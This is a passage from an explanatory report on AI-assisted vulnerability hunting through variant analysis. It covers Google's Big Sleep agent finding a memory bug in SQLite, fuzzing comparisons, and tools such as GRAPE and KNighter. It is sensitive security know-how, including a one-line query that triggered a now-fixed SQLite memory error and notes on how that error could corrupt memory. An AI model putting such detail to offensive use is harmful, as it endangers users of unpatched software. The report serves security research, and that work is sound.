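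### Why the same accuracy yields fewer real bugs

BugStone's precision was 92.2% on the test set, 61.5% in the kernel sample and 40% in the workqueue example. Such a spread can arise even if the model judges equally well each time, because precision also depends on how common faulty code is:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, the share of examined functions that are faulty. r is the recall, the share of faulty functions that the model flags, and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of sound functions that it flags. The numerator represents the real bugs among the reports, and the denominator represents all reports.

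Suppose the model found every faulty call in the workqueue example, so r is 100%. Then 4 of the 197 calls were faulty, which makes b about 2%. The model flagged 6 of the 193 sound calls, so f is about 3.1%. With these values, the formula gives the observed precision of 40%.

Now suppose a model with the same recall and false-alarm rate reads all 20,000 functions of the image viewer, two of which are faulty. It flags both, along with about 622 sound functions. Only 2 of the 624 reports are real, a precision of about 0.3%. The result changes with the base rate as follows:

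| Share of functions that are faulty | Precision | Reports to check per real bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in BugStone's test set | 97% | 1.03 |
| 1 in 10 | 78% | 1.3 |
| 4 in 197, as in the workqueue example | 40% | 2.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 32 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 312 |

The last row assumes a base rate of 1 in 10,000, which is an illustration, since nobody knows the true figure for a real program. It also assumes full recall, which is optimistic. The false-alarm rate comes from only six errors, and a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 7% could easily have produced them. That range would put precision between roughly 0.1% and 1%.

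The calculation also assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 3.1% when the model no longer has a rule to check, but the prompt comparison suggests that it would rise. If Llama-4 flagged 72% of sound functions, as it did when given no clue, only about one report in 8,700 would be real, hardly better than picking functions at random. A seed therefore directs the search to code where faults are more common and also makes false alarms rarer.

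Under the formula, precision could have fallen from the test set to the kernel because violations were rarer there. If Llama-4's recall was 85.8% in both, about 11% of the kernel code it checked broke a rule, compared with half of the test set. Its false-alarm rate in the kernel would then have been 6.6%, close to the 7% on the test set, so the model would have been about as accurate in the kernel.

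Seed bugs also differ in how likely similar code is to contain the same mistake. Wu and colleagues list three things that affect how often a mistake recurs: how often programmers call the function, how easy it is to misuse, and how consistently they apply the safeguard. The kernel function that raises a counter even when it fails caused more than ninety bugs in a few hundred calls, so a searcher who starts from one of those bugs can expect a high proportion of hits. A seed bug from a rare slip might lead to no others.

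To keep 40% precision at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the searcher would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 1.5 in 10,000, roughly one two-hundredth of its value in the workqueue example. Running the code is one way to get close to that rate. An agent that reports only flaws it has triggered under AddressSanitizer will submit few false alarms about memory errors. The low base rate then adds work instead of lowering precision, because the agent has to test and discard hundreds of suspicions for each real one.

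### Whether bugs cluster near earlier bugs

BugStone checks a rule everywhere the function appears in the kernel. A searcher can also use a seed bug more crudely, by reading more of the file that contained it. Researchers were testing whether bugs cluster within files long before language models could review code.

In *Predicting Faults from Cached History* (2007), Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues studied seven open-source projects with more than 200,000 revisions in total. They reasoned that a programmer who misunderstands a piece of code will probably make several mistakes in it. Their algorithm keeps a list of suspect files, which starts with the largest files and is limited to 10% of the project. When developers fix a bug in an unlisted file, the algorithm adds that file and others they had often changed with it. It can also add new and recently changed files, and it drops old entries to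 make room.

A prediction counts as correct if the file was already on the list when developers fixed a bug in it. The algorithm predicted 73% to 95% of bugs, depending on the project. With a list of 10% of the functions, it predicted 46% to 72%. These are best-case figures, because Kim and colleagues tried many combinations of settings on each project's history and report the best results. The study also covers bugs of every kind and does not report vulnerabilities separately.

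Rahman, Posnett and colleagues (2011) asked in *BugCache for Inspections* whether such a list would save a human reviewer work. They rebuilt the algorithm and ran it on five projects. The listed files were much longer than average, so a list of 10% of the files covered 20% to 30% of the code. The listed code still had more bugs per line than the rest of the project.

But a much simpler method did about as well. Rahman and colleagues ranked files by the number of bugs that developers had already fixed in them, then selected files from the top until they had 20% of the project's code. The original algorithm was measurably better on only one project, the Apache web server, and the difference there was small. A file's association with other buggy files added little to its own bug history, since leaving out the files that developers had changed together with a buggy file made no significant difference.

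For vulnerabilities in particular, the main evidence comes from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. In *Predicting Vulnerable Software Components*, Neuhaus, Zimmermann and colleagues matched Mozilla's security advisories to the code that developers had changed in response. They treated each source file and its header file as one component. By January 2007, developers had made security fixes in 424 of the 10,452 components, or 4%.

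Later data from Neuhaus and colleagues support the folk belief that components with past vulnerabilities are likely to have more, although they concluded that their advisory counts contradict it. Of the 424 components with past vulnerabilities, 292 appeared in only one advisory and 132 in two or more. But between January and late July 2007, 81 of the 424 (19%) needed another security fix, compared with 68 of about 10,000 components without a past vulnerability (0.7%). Components with a past vulnerability were about 28 times as likely to need a new security fix.

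In their comparison, Neuhaus and colleagues overlook how few components had any history of vulnerabilities. A past vulnerability can greatly raise the chance of another even if most vulnerable components have only one advisory. But the factor of 28 does not prove that one mistake leads to the next. The components with the most advisories handle scripts from web pages, which attackers can control directly, and security researchers probably examine that code more often. Some later fixes may also have repaired earlier incomplete ones.

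Neuhaus and colleagues found another kind of pattern, in the imports and function calls that vulnerable components share. Of the 14 components that imported the header file nsNodeUtils.h, 13 had needed security fixes. A statistical model trained on imports identified 45% of the vulnerable components in data not used for training. When the researchers used function calls instead, 70% of the components the model flagged were vulnerable, compared with 4% overall. These scores may be somewhat too high because the researchers divided the components at random, so a single fix that touched several files could appear in both the training and test data.

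A better test is whether the model can identify vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet. The project's page at Saarland University lists ten components that the model ranked as most likely to be vulnerable, and reports that five of them later needed security fixes. The sample is small, but half is far above the rate for ordinary components. Neuhaus and colleagues suggest that some kinds of work, such as running scripts, are riskier than others, and that a component's imports and calls show which kind of work it does.

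This evidence supports looking near an earlier bug, but it does not show what to look for. In Mozilla, 81% of the components with a past vulnerability needed no further security fix in the following half year. A searcher who knows only the component still has to work out what might be wrong with it, as in open-ended discovery.

### What a seed costs

A searcher who concentrates on code near or similar to a known bug will read less of everything else. In Mozilla, 68 of the 149 components that needed security fixes in 2007 (46%) had never needed one before, so a searcher who examined only previously fixed components would have missed them. BugStone leaves out a larger share. Wu and colleagues excluded 1,021 of their 1,910 patches because the method does not cover those kinds of bugs, which include errors in how parallel tasks interact and bugs spread across several functions.

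A seed can also mislead the searcher within the code it points to. When told to check whether callers test the result of clk_prepare, BugStone's model also flagged clk_prepare_enable, a different function with a similar name. InfraScope, Dong and colleagues' search tool, missed some flaws because it followed the reference bug too closely. Human searchers can make the same mistake, as did those who found only clones of Chromium's style-sheet bug.

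The greatest danger is a seed commit that only partly fixes the bug, because the searcher may take the faulty repair as a model of safe code. A searcher who learned from FreeType's 2014 fix that the code must limit an image's dimensions would have seen a limit in place and missed the flaw that attackers exploited in 2020.

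## Big Sleep's 2024 SQLite finding

Big Sleep found its first real-world flaw in the autumn of 2024 using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model that newer ones have since surpassed. The seed commit, the change that created the bug, and the change that fixed it are all public, so anyone can compare them and judge how much the seed helped.

### Project Naptime

Glazunov and Brand presented Naptime, the forerunner of Big Sleep, in June 2024. They and their colleagues had been working on it since mid-2023, focusing particularly on automating variant analysis. The name is a joke about the naps researchers could take while the system did their job.

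They set out five principles for testing models on this kind of work. A model needs room to reason at length before it answers, the ability to run the target program and correct its near misses, and specialised tools such as a debugger. Software should check each proposed solution automatically, so that nobody has to judge whether an explanation only sounds plausible. Researchers should also start many separate runs, because models explore several theories very inefficiently within a single run.

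The agent had four tools. A code browser showed the source of any function and listed the places that used it. A Python tool did calculations and built complicated inputs. A debugger ran the target, which was compiled with AddressSanitizer, and let the agent pause it and inspect its state. The agent used a reporting tool to give up or claim success, and a separate controller then checked whether the program had crashed.

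Glazunov and Brand tested this design on CyberSecEval 2, Meta's benchmark of small artificial programs with vulnerabilities. Meta's original test gave the model a whole source file and asked for one input, with no written reasoning and no chance to try the input. One of the programs copies part of its input into a 32-byte buffer without checking the length, much as parser A does. The input has to begin with a number and a stated length. GPT-4 answered Meta's prompt with a row of Bs and As, which the program would read as a length of more than a billion and reject. A model that can run the program could notice the rejection and build a valid input.

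The scores below are for GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With 20 attempts, a model gets credit for its best one.

| Tests | Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Memory corruption | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
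| Memory corruption | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Memory corruption, corrected | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Memory corruption, corrected | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

Glazunov and Brand report that the top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the memory corruption tests. Both comparisons are between Meta's published scores, which came from single attempts, and the best result from up to 20 attempts. Repeated attempts explain little of the gain on the buffer overflow tests, since GPT-4 Turbo reached only 0.20 in 20 attempts with Meta's prompt.

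The second figure needs a larger correction. Some of the memory corruption programs contained a helper function that stopped the program whenever it read a character other than a hexadecimal digit, so a model could cause a crash without finding the intended vulnerability. After Glazunov and Brand removed this shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best score, 0.58. On the corrected tests, Naptime had a clear advantage only with repeated attempts. With a single attempt, it helped GPT-4 Turbo slightly and did worse than Meta's prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

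A small hint also made a large difference in the tests. Meta's prompt for the buffer overflow tests did not mention a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling the model to find and exploit one, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

They cautioned against reading too much into such scores. An isolated challenge always contains a bug, and the way to deliver input is always clear. In real research, much of the work is choosing where to look and understanding what an attacker can control. They compared solving these challenges to running a fuzzer on one chosen part of the code during a manual review, and thought AI tools needed substantial progress before they would affect a security researcher's daily work.

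### From small programs to SQLite

Naptime became Big Sleep when Google DeepMind joined the project. Google Project Zero focused on variant analysis partly because it suited the models of the time, and partly because attackers kept using variants of bugs that developers had already patched. The team concluded that fuzzing was missing these variants and that attackers found it worthwhile to look for them by hand.

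The SQLite work was the Big Sleep team's first extensive variant analysis experiment on real software. Until then, the team had mainly measured progress on small programs with known vulnerabilities. Competitors in a US government contest had found a crash in SQLite that summer, and the team wanted to see whether Big Sleep could find something more serious.

The team collected recent commits to SQLite and discarded trivial and documentation-only changes by hand. Each remaining commit could then be the starting point for searching HEAD, the newest version of the code.

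This procedure doesn't quite match the team's argument for variant analysis, which starts from a vulnerability that developers have fixed. The team chose seed commits for being recent and substantial, so a new feature, a speed improvement or an ordinary repair could qualify. Some commits may not have fixed any mistake. The agent therefore had to decide whether each commit was related to security and, if so, what the mistake had been.

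### A row number used as an array position

The bug is in generate_series, an SQLite extension that produces lists of numbers. For example, the query `SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1)` returns the numbers from 1 to 10. The list is a virtual table, which a query can read like an ordinary table even though SQLite computes its rows on demand. A query can also include a WHERE clause, which sets conditions on the rows it returns.

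Before running such a query, SQLite's planner passes the conditions to a function that belongs to the virtual table. For generate_series this function is seriesBestIndex, which works out which conditions can reduce the work of running the query. Each condition's iColumn field holds the number of the column it applies to. The columns value, start, stop and step are numbered 0 to 3. Users can also refer to a row by its rowid, an identifying number. The rowid isn't one of these columns, so SQLite sets iColumn to −1 for conditions on it.

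The function stores the positions of conditions on start, stop and step in the first three slots of an array called aIdx. It finds the slot by subtracting 1 from the column number, so a condition on start goes into slot 0. For a condition on the rowid, the subtraction gives −2, which is outside the array.

SQLite's developers had added an assertion here, a check that halts the program if an assumption is false. This assertion requires the slot number to be between 0 and 2. The agent worked with a debug build that included assertions, so a query with a rowid condition halted at this line.

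Release builds leave the assertion out, so the program keeps running. Each slot is four bytes, so a write to slot −2 lands eight bytes before the start of the array. In the team's tests, this overwrote half of a pointer that the program uses to find the next condition. The program then follows the damaged pointer on its next pass through the loop. The exact effect depends on the compiler and its settings. The team judged the bug likely to be exploitable but did not present a working exploit.

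The mistake dates from 22 August 2024, when SQLite's *Check-in [d50b784807]* (2024) extended generate_series to use conditions on value. Until then, seriesBestIndex had skipped all conditions with a column number below 1, which covered both value and the rowid. The check-in replaced that check with one that singled out column 0, so rowid conditions were no longer skipped. On 9 October, SQLite's *Check-in [41d58a01]* (2024) fixed the mistake by putting the old check back around the new code.

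| Condition on | Column number | Before 22 August | 22 August to 9 October | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rowid | −1 | Skipped | Slot −2, outside the array | Skipped |
| value | 0 | Skipped | Handled separately | Handled separately |
| start | 1 | Slot 0 | Slot 0 | Slot 0 |
| stop | 2 | Slot 1 | Slot 1 | Slot 1 |
| step | 3 | Slot 2 | Slot 2 | Slot 2 |

The bug existed for 48 days and never reached an official release. SQLite's developers fixed it on the day the team reported it. The team's bug report, reproduced in CXSecurity's *SQLite3 generate_series Stack Buffer Underflow* (2024), describes the impact as limited because SQLite includes generate_series by default only in its command-line shell, not in the library that other programs build on. CXSecurity nevertheless rates the risk as high.

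### The agent's route to the crash

The seed in the team's published run was commit 1976c3f7. According to SQLite (2024), the developers made this change on 4 June 2024 to improve how the query planner handles conditions shared by several branches of an OR. The commit adds a function, termFromWhereClause, that looks up a condition by its number, and changes two planner functions, allocateIndexInfo and whereLoopAddVirtualOne. It also changes the virtual table for FTS5, SQLite's text search.

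From this diff the agent reached the memory error in five stages:

1. It summarized the change and guessed that earlier code had matched conditions to the wrong numbers. It expected any remaining vulnerability to involve the handling of conditions in the two planner functions.
2. After reading more code, it adapted a test that came with the commit and ran it in the debugger. The test failed because it needed an extension called tcl, which this build lacked.
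3. The agent reasoned that it still needed some virtual table to reach whereLoopAddVirtualOne. It searched for the ones built into the SQLite shell, found several, and picked generate_series as a starting point.
4. It wrote queries that might cause "incorrect constraint handling", without specifying what the error would be. The planner passed the conditions to seriesBestIndex, and the assertion there failed.
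5. The agent then traced the failure to iColumn, recalled that a rowid condition has the number −1, and wrote a query to trigger exactly that case: `SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1`.

The agent's explanation after the crash was much more precise than its earlier theory, but it contained two mistakes. The agent swapped the column numbers of `stop` and `step`, and it implied that a condition on `value` would also trip the assertion, although the code handles that column earlier. Neither mistake mattered for the query the agent wrote.

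The published steps end with the failed assertion, which shows that the program reached a state its developers had ruled out, but not that an attacker could exploit it. The evidence of memory corruption is in the bug report, which describes a second build, without assertions, in which AddressSanitizer caught the invalid write. The report credits Sergei Glazunov, and it is unclear how much of this analysis the agent did.

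### Whether the bug was a variant

The seed commit is eleven weeks older than the bug. When the developers made that change in June, seriesBestIndex still skipped rowid conditions, so no search for related mistakes would have found this one at the time. A programmer can repeat an old mistake in new code, but the two mistakes here are also of different kinds. The seed commit fixed how the planner numbers conditions shared between OR branches, while seriesBestIndex failed to allow for a special column number.

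Zheng and colleagues define a variant as a bug with the same root cause as a previously fixed one. The new bug meets that definition only if the root cause is something as broad as "virtual tables mishandle conditions". The definition based on attack paths fits no better. The developers described the seed as a fix for an item in their bug tracker, but nothing in their comment suggests a vulnerability, so there is no known attack whose path the new bug could share. The definition by Wu and colleagues comes closest. Every virtual table has to allow for −1 in iColumn, and several tables that failed to do so would form a recurring pattern. But the seed doesn't contain an example of that mistake, because the FTS5 code in its diff checks for negative column numbers and handles them correctly.

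Google Project Zero acknowledges that the bug is "only loosely related" to the seed and says this often happens in manual variant analysis, because understanding one bug leads people to other problems. This fits Stone's broad use of the term, which includes a closer audit of the component that contained an earlier bug. Some press coverage did not mention that the connection was loose. SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed* reported that the agent had looked for an issue similar to a recently patched vulnerability.

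The result is best described as a zero-day found through a seeded search. It is poor evidence that the agent could recognize the same mistake in a different place, because the seed did not contain the mistake the agent found.

### What led the agent there

On the day of the announcement, Willison (2024), a software developer and commentator, offered the most common interpretation in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*. He argued that language models are good at pattern matching, so giving them a description of an earlier vulnerability is a good way to find new ones. The FTS5 code gives this view some support. It contains several checks for negative column numbers, and a careful reader could have inferred a rule from them and looked for virtual tables that broke it. But the agent's published reasoning shows no sign of this, and the agent first mentions the special number after the crash.

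The seed more plausibly helped by directing the agent's attention to a part of the program that happened to contain an unrelated bug. The agent chose whereLoopAddVirtualOne because the seed commit had changed it. The crash report in CXSecurity lists the function calls that ended in the invalid write. In that list, whereLoopAddVirtualOne is two calls above seriesBestIndex, with only SQLite's general routine for consulting virtual tables in between. Once the agent tried to reach whereLoopAddVirtualOne through generate_series, it was bound to run seriesBestIndex as well.

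Prior knowledge of SQLite also helped the model. The team noticed that in other runs it often wrote queries with generate_series without first looking up which virtual tables existed, and remarked that the agent seemed to know far more about SQLite than the researchers did. No report of this bug existed for the model to have learned from, but general familiarity with a popular open-source program would make it easier to write a valid query. That advantage might not carry over to a program the model had never seen.

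Chance may have contributed too. In the published run, the agent turned to generate_series only after the original test failed because an extension was missing. If that extension had been installed, the agent might have worked on a different virtual table instead. The assertion also made the error obvious as soon as a suitable query ran. An agent with a release build might have seen nothing unusual unless AddressSanitizer was enabled.

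These explanations are compatible, and one successful run can't show how much each contributed. Judging by the published record, the seed's location was more useful than any rule in it, and the agent worked out the rest from its knowledge of SQLite and by experimenting.

### Why fuzzers had missed the bug

A one-line query can trigger the bug, and SQLite is one of the more heavily fuzzed open-source programs, so Google Project Zero investigated why nobody had found it earlier. The bug had been missed largely because existing fuzzers were not testing the right code. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, used a build of SQLite without generate_series. Another fuzzing setup included a version of seriesBestIndex from before the mistake. A configuration for AFL, a widely used fuzzer, did test the same shell program that the agent had, but few people seemed to use that configuration.

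The team then tried to find the bug with AFL, following SQLite's own instructions and confirming that the starting examples contained the words generate_series and rowid. After 150 CPU-hours, about six days on a single processor core, AFL had not triggered the bug. Adding the relevant words to AFL's dictionary, the list of terms it inserts into inputs, didn't solve the problem. AFL seemed able to find the bug quickly only from an example very close to the crashing query.

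AFL can easily miss this bug because it chooses which inputs to keep changing by whether they make the program run new code. In seriesBestIndex, a rowid condition runs the same lines as a harmless condition on start or stop, and only the number in iColumn differs, so AFL gets no signal that it is getting closer. Someone reading the code can see that iColumn can be −1 and work out what the subtraction will do with it.

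This is a real difference between the two methods, but the comparison was narrow. AFL changes its inputs with little regard for grammar, and SQL's grammar is strict, so SQLite rejects most of what AFL produces. A fuzzer designed to generate valid SQL would have been a stronger comparison, and 150 CPU-hours is not a long run. Without a figure for the agent's computing use, we also can't compare how much computing the two methods needed.

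The comparison also began with a bug that the agent had already found, so it couldn't reveal bugs that AFL finds and the agent misses. The team didn't claim that its agent was better overall, and thought a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably be at least as effective at finding vulnerabilities.

### The dispute over "first"

The team believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding a previously unknown "exploitable memory-safety ...". Several of those qualifiers exclude earlier discoveries.

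One such discovery came from the AI Cyber Challenge, the contest that had prompted the choice of SQLite. Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* describes how the team's system, Atlantis, found a bug in FTS5 during the semifinal. FTS5 accepts options as name-value pairs, but the faulty function didn't check that every name had a value after it. If a user gave only the name, the function read a zero from one place past the last option and tried to use it as a memory address, which crashed the program.

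Atlantis found this bug even though its makers did not know that SQLite would be a target, and the contest gave no points for bugs that its organizers had not planted. Openwall (2024), a security project that relayed the news that August, noted that the team had reported the bug to SQLite through the usual channel. Georgia Tech quotes Hanqing Zhao, who led the group that spotted the bug, as calling the achievement "entirely autonomous, without any human intervention". In Big Sleep's experiment, by contrast, people chose the program and filtered the commits.

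The fix for Team Atlanta's bug is also a small case of manual variant analysis. On 6 August, SQLite's maintainer corrected the faulty function and added the same check to two similar ones. Those were sensible places to look for a variant, but neither contained one because both functions already rejected incomplete pairs at the start. He later removed the unnecessary checks.

Whether Google's claim holds depends mostly on what counts as "exploitable". Team Atlanta's bug involves an invalid read, so it is reasonable to call it a memory-safety issue. Google treated it as less serious because it only crashes the program, while the bug Big Sleep found in seriesBestIndex can overwrite memory. Anyone who counts a forced crash as exploitation would say that Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, came first. A stricter reader could object to both, since each attack requires getting SQLite to run a statement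 the attacker chose, and neither team published an exploit that took control of the program.

ITPro noted that Google limited its claim to memory-safety bugs and acknowledged that AI tools had found other kinds earlier. In October 2024 the company Protect AI announced Vulnhuntr, a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to examine Python programs. Its developers said it had found more than a dozen zero-days in large open-source projects, Lyons reported for the technology news site The Register. Google replied that these were other types of bug.

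So the claim is defensible as worded, but AI systems had found previously unknown flaws in real software before Big Sleep did. Google claimed another first in 2025, when The Record reported that Big Sleep had discovered CVE-2025-6965, another SQLite flaw. Google said only attackers had known about it.

### What Google did not publish

The announcement describes one success in detail but doesn't give a success rate, the number of commits the team used as seeds, or the number of times the agent ran on each. If there were 100 commits and 20 runs on each, the agent would have had 2,000 chances to find something, and one success in 2,000 runs is a very different result from one in 20. The actual number of runs could be far from either figure.

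The team also didn't say how many false reports the search produced. The controller would have rejected any claim without a crash, so vague suspicions shouldn't have reached the team as successes. But failed assertions and harmless crashes would have passed that check, and somebody would have had to sort them from real vulnerabilities. Without the number of such reports, nobody can calculate the search's precision. Its recall is also unknown, because nobody knows how many other bugs that version of SQLite contained. The team gave no figures for computing cost or for the time its members spent on preparation and review.

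The commit of 22 August would have been an especially informative seed. Its diff shows the new check replacing the old one, so an agent that received it would have had the mistake in its input. The commit may well have been in the team's collection, since it was a substantial change and newer than the seed from June. The announcement doesn't mention whether the agent received it or, if it did, what happened.

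Results for the other seeds would also help show how much the June commit contributed. The team mentions several runs in which the model used generate_series but doesn't identify the commits those runs started from. If commits from unrelated parts of SQLite had led the agent to the same bug, the June commit would have contributed little to the discovery. If only commits about virtual tables did, the location supplied by the June commit was probably essential.

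Most importantly, the team reported no runs without a seed commit. Without one, an agent with the same tools, build and number of attempts might have used detailed knowledge of SQLite to try a rowid condition on generate_series, or it might have spent all its attempts elsewhere in the code.

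## How variants are searched for

Big Sleep's agent received a diff and decided for itself what to do next. Most other systems divide the search for variants into steps, and the search can fail at any of them:

| Step | In the image viewer | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the seed bug | Parser A copies a caption without checking its stated length | The description covers the crash but not the missing check |
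| Generalize it | Code must compare a length stated in a file with the space available | The rule is too narrow to include parser D, or so broad that it covers half the program |
| Collect candidates | The caption code in parsers B to E | The search never reaches parser D |
| Judge each candidate | Only parser D lacks the check | The searcher overlooks parser B's check and raises a false alarm |
| Confirm by running the code | A format D file with a long caption causes an overrun | Nobody can build a file that reaches the suspect code |

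Few methods automate all five steps. BugStone, for example, stops after the fourth and leaves the fifth to human reviewers. The methods differ most in how they express the general rule, and this largely determines which variants they can recognize.

### Copied code and hand-written queries

Clone detectors barely generalize. They turn the vulnerable code into a signature, a compact form that can be compared quickly, and look for matches elsewhere. This works because programmers often copy code between projects, and a patch to the original doesn't automatically reach the copies. *ReDeBug* (Jang, Agrawal and Brumley) describes a text-based search fast enough to cover every program in an operating system distribution. *VUDDY* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2017) reports more than 200 unpatched copies of vulnerable code in the source code of smartphone firmware, the software that comes installed on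 a phone.

The image viewer shows why it is hard to decide how closely code must match. The fix to parser A added one line, so the function looks almost the same before and after. A detector that ignores small differences will also flag parser B, which already has the check. A stricter detector will miss parser D if its copying loop is written differently from parser A's. *MVP*, a paper on another detector, attributes both false alarms and missed bugs to this problem. Its method takes one signature from the vulnerability and another from the patch.

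Other detectors compare the structure of the code instead of its text. *VGraph* (2020) reports a precision of 98% and a recall of 97% for such a method. The method found over 100 more vulnerable clones than ReDeBug among heavily edited copies, so text matching evidently misses many of them. But these scores apply only to copies. If the programmer of parser D never saw parser A, there is no copy to detect, and clones were rare among the variants in the Chromium survey.

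An analyst can go further by writing the rule as a query. GitHub's CodeQL turns a program into a database that analysts can search by structure and by how data moves. For the image viewer, a query could look for every copying operation that uses a length from a file without checking it first, whatever the variables are named. But if the analyst listed only the standard copying functions, the query would miss a loop in parser D that copies one byte at a time.

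Once an analyst has written a query, running it takes only computing time, and it returns exactly the code that meets its conditions. Zheng and colleagues argue that such queries fit particular bugs so closely that they produce both false alarms and misses. They also object that these query tools must compile the program first, which makes a scan of Chromium on a desktop computer take more than six hours.

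### GRAPE: four marks in a bug report

Zheng and colleagues designed GRAPE to make these rules quicker to write and run. An analyst reads the report of a fixed bug and marks four things in the code. In the case of the list box in Chromium's PDF reader, they are:

- **Context:** the function or class that contains the bug. Here it is the function that saves the list box.
- **Assumption:** what the developers expected to be true, namely that the list box still exists.
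- **Violation:** the operation that can make the assumption false. Here it is the call that updates the user's selection, which can run an attacker's script.
- **Abuse:** the later operation that relies on the assumption, in this case reading from the list box.

The patch makes this easier, because the check that developers added usually shows which assumption they had overlooked. Combining the four parts gives a search for each kind of variant in the Chromium survey. To find clones, GRAPE searches for the violation followed by the abuse. For similar callers, the analyst supplies the names of sibling functions, such as those that save check boxes and combo boxes. This search found the combo box flaw, which dated from March 2017. For the same callee, GRAPE searches for the violation alone and then checks whether an abuse follows. For a callee chain, it searches for calls to the save function,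 since any code that calls this function may also lose the list box.

GRAPE can also collect some violations automatically. When developers check that an object still exists immediately after calling a function, they evidently believe the function can destroy it. GRAPE lists the functions that are followed by such checks, then finds other calls to them that lack a check. For bugs in Chromium's user interface, this identified 68 dangerous functions and produced 27 reports, seven of which were real bugs. One of these bugs involved a function that handles generated passwords. Developers had added a check after one call to it because of an earlier bug, but new code in July 2023 called it without the check. GRAPE found the mistake in June 2024.

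The tool searches the program's text without compiling it, so it can scan Chromium's 46 million lines in 12 minutes. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a first-year doctoral student needs about five minutes to mark up a bug report. They found 24 new bugs in Chromium and two Microsoft programs, and count 21 of them as vulnerabilities.

On Chromium, GRAPE made 49 reports, of which 26 were real and 23 were false alarms, a precision of 53%. With its abuse rules turned off, which left a plain text search for violations, it produced 168 false alarms. The comparison therefore measures what those rules add, not how GRAPE performs against a rival tool. Nearly all of the improvement came from the user-interface pattern, where false alarms fell from 143 to 20. For the two arithmetic overflow patterns, the abuse rules removed nothing because the analyst's description of the violation was already specific.

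The remaining 23 false alarms show the limits of working from text. In ten cases, the code was already safe, but GRAPE did not recognize the protection. In eight, nothing used the object after its destruction. In four, GRAPE confused two functions with the same name, and in the last, a language feature kept the object alive. Zheng and colleagues needed two hours to rule them all out.

GRAPE's developers estimated how many bugs it misses by starting it from known bug reports and checking whether it found the known variants. As far as they could tell, it found them all. The test was easy, because they had designed GRAPE's four searches by studying many of the same reports. All four searches could still miss a version of parser D with unfamiliar function names.

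GRAPE does not run the program, which weakened some of its reports. Security reviewers downgraded two reports of user-interface flaws because they lacked a working demonstration. An overflow in the graphics library was hard to confirm even after a developer built a demonstration, because reproducing the overflow took weeks of running time.

### KNighter: a language model writes the checker

GRAPE still needs a person to mark up each bug report. *KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the equivalent task to o3-mini, an OpenAI model. KNighter turns a Linux patch into a checker, a small add-on for an existing static analysis tool that follows possible paths through the code. It uses the model mainly to write the checker, which then scans the kernel without calling the model, whereas BugStone has a model read every candidate.

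One of their examples concerns devm_kzalloc, a kernel function that reserves memory and returns an empty address if it fails. The kernel uses it more than 7,000 times, so having a model read every use would be expensive. KNighter works from a single patch in five stages:

1. The model reads the patch and the whole function around it, then states the bug pattern. Here the pattern is that code uses the result of devm_kzalloc without checking it.
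2. It plans how a checker could detect the pattern.
3. It writes the checker, and another agent repairs any compilation errors.
4. KNighter runs the checker on the code before and after the patch. The checker passes if it gives fewer warnings on the patched version, and fewer than 50 there.
5. The checker scans the whole kernel. If it reports 20 or more problems, a model examines a sample of five. If more than one is a false alarm, KNighter revises the checker, up to three times.

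The checker for `devm_kzalloc` labels each new piece of memory as unchecked, changes the label when the code tests the address, and warns if the code uses memory that is still unchecked. An early version failed to recognize a test written with `unlikely`, a marker that tells the compiler a condition is rare. The model identified the resulting false alarm and corrected the checker. The checker found three new bugs.

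The fourth stage tests the checker against the seed bug and its patch, which none of the other methods so far do. The patch supplies one example of faulty code and one of sound code, so software can reject a bad checker before anyone relies on it. A searcher without a seed bug has no such pair of examples for the particular mistake. But two examples can't show how well the checker works on other code, and a checker can pass the test while still flagging some of the patched code.

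Yang and colleagues tested KNighter on 61 patches covering ten types of bug. It produced checkers that passed the fourth stage for 39 of the patches. In the fifth stage, 26 of these checkers were acceptable immediately and 11 more after revision, for a total of 37. The researchers attributed the failures on the other 22 patches to the stated bug pattern in two cases, the plan in seven and the code in 13. So the model usually understood the mistake but could not always write a program to detect it. Newer models write better code, so KNighter might now succeed with more patches.

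It did worst on buffer overflows, where it failed on three of five patches, and on use-after-free bugs, where it failed on four of seven. Static analysis often can't determine how large data will be or in what order parallel tasks will run. A bug like parser A's is therefore one of the types this method handles worst.

Sixteen of the 37 acceptable checkers reported nothing in the current kernel. The others produced 90 reports that a model judged to be bugs, and the researchers confirmed 61 of them, a precision of 68%. Most of the false alarms (18 of 29) came from losing track of conditions, such as an earlier check that had already made the code safe.

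In a separate test, the model that filters reports kept all seven real bugs in a sample of 79 reports, along with 22 false alarms. Seven bugs are too few to establish that it rarely rejects a real one. Even if it rejected a third of real bugs in general, it would still keep all seven about 6% of the time.

KNighter found 92 new kernel bugs, of which developers had confirmed 77 and fixed 57. Sixteen received CVE numbers, the identifiers used in public lists of vulnerabilities. After seeing that KNighter did well on bugs involving empty addresses, Yang and colleagues added 100 patches of that type to the original 61 test patches, and these additions led to 30 of the 92 bugs. The model cost about $0.24 per patch, but the researchers also spent around 40 hours building three example checkers for it to learn from.

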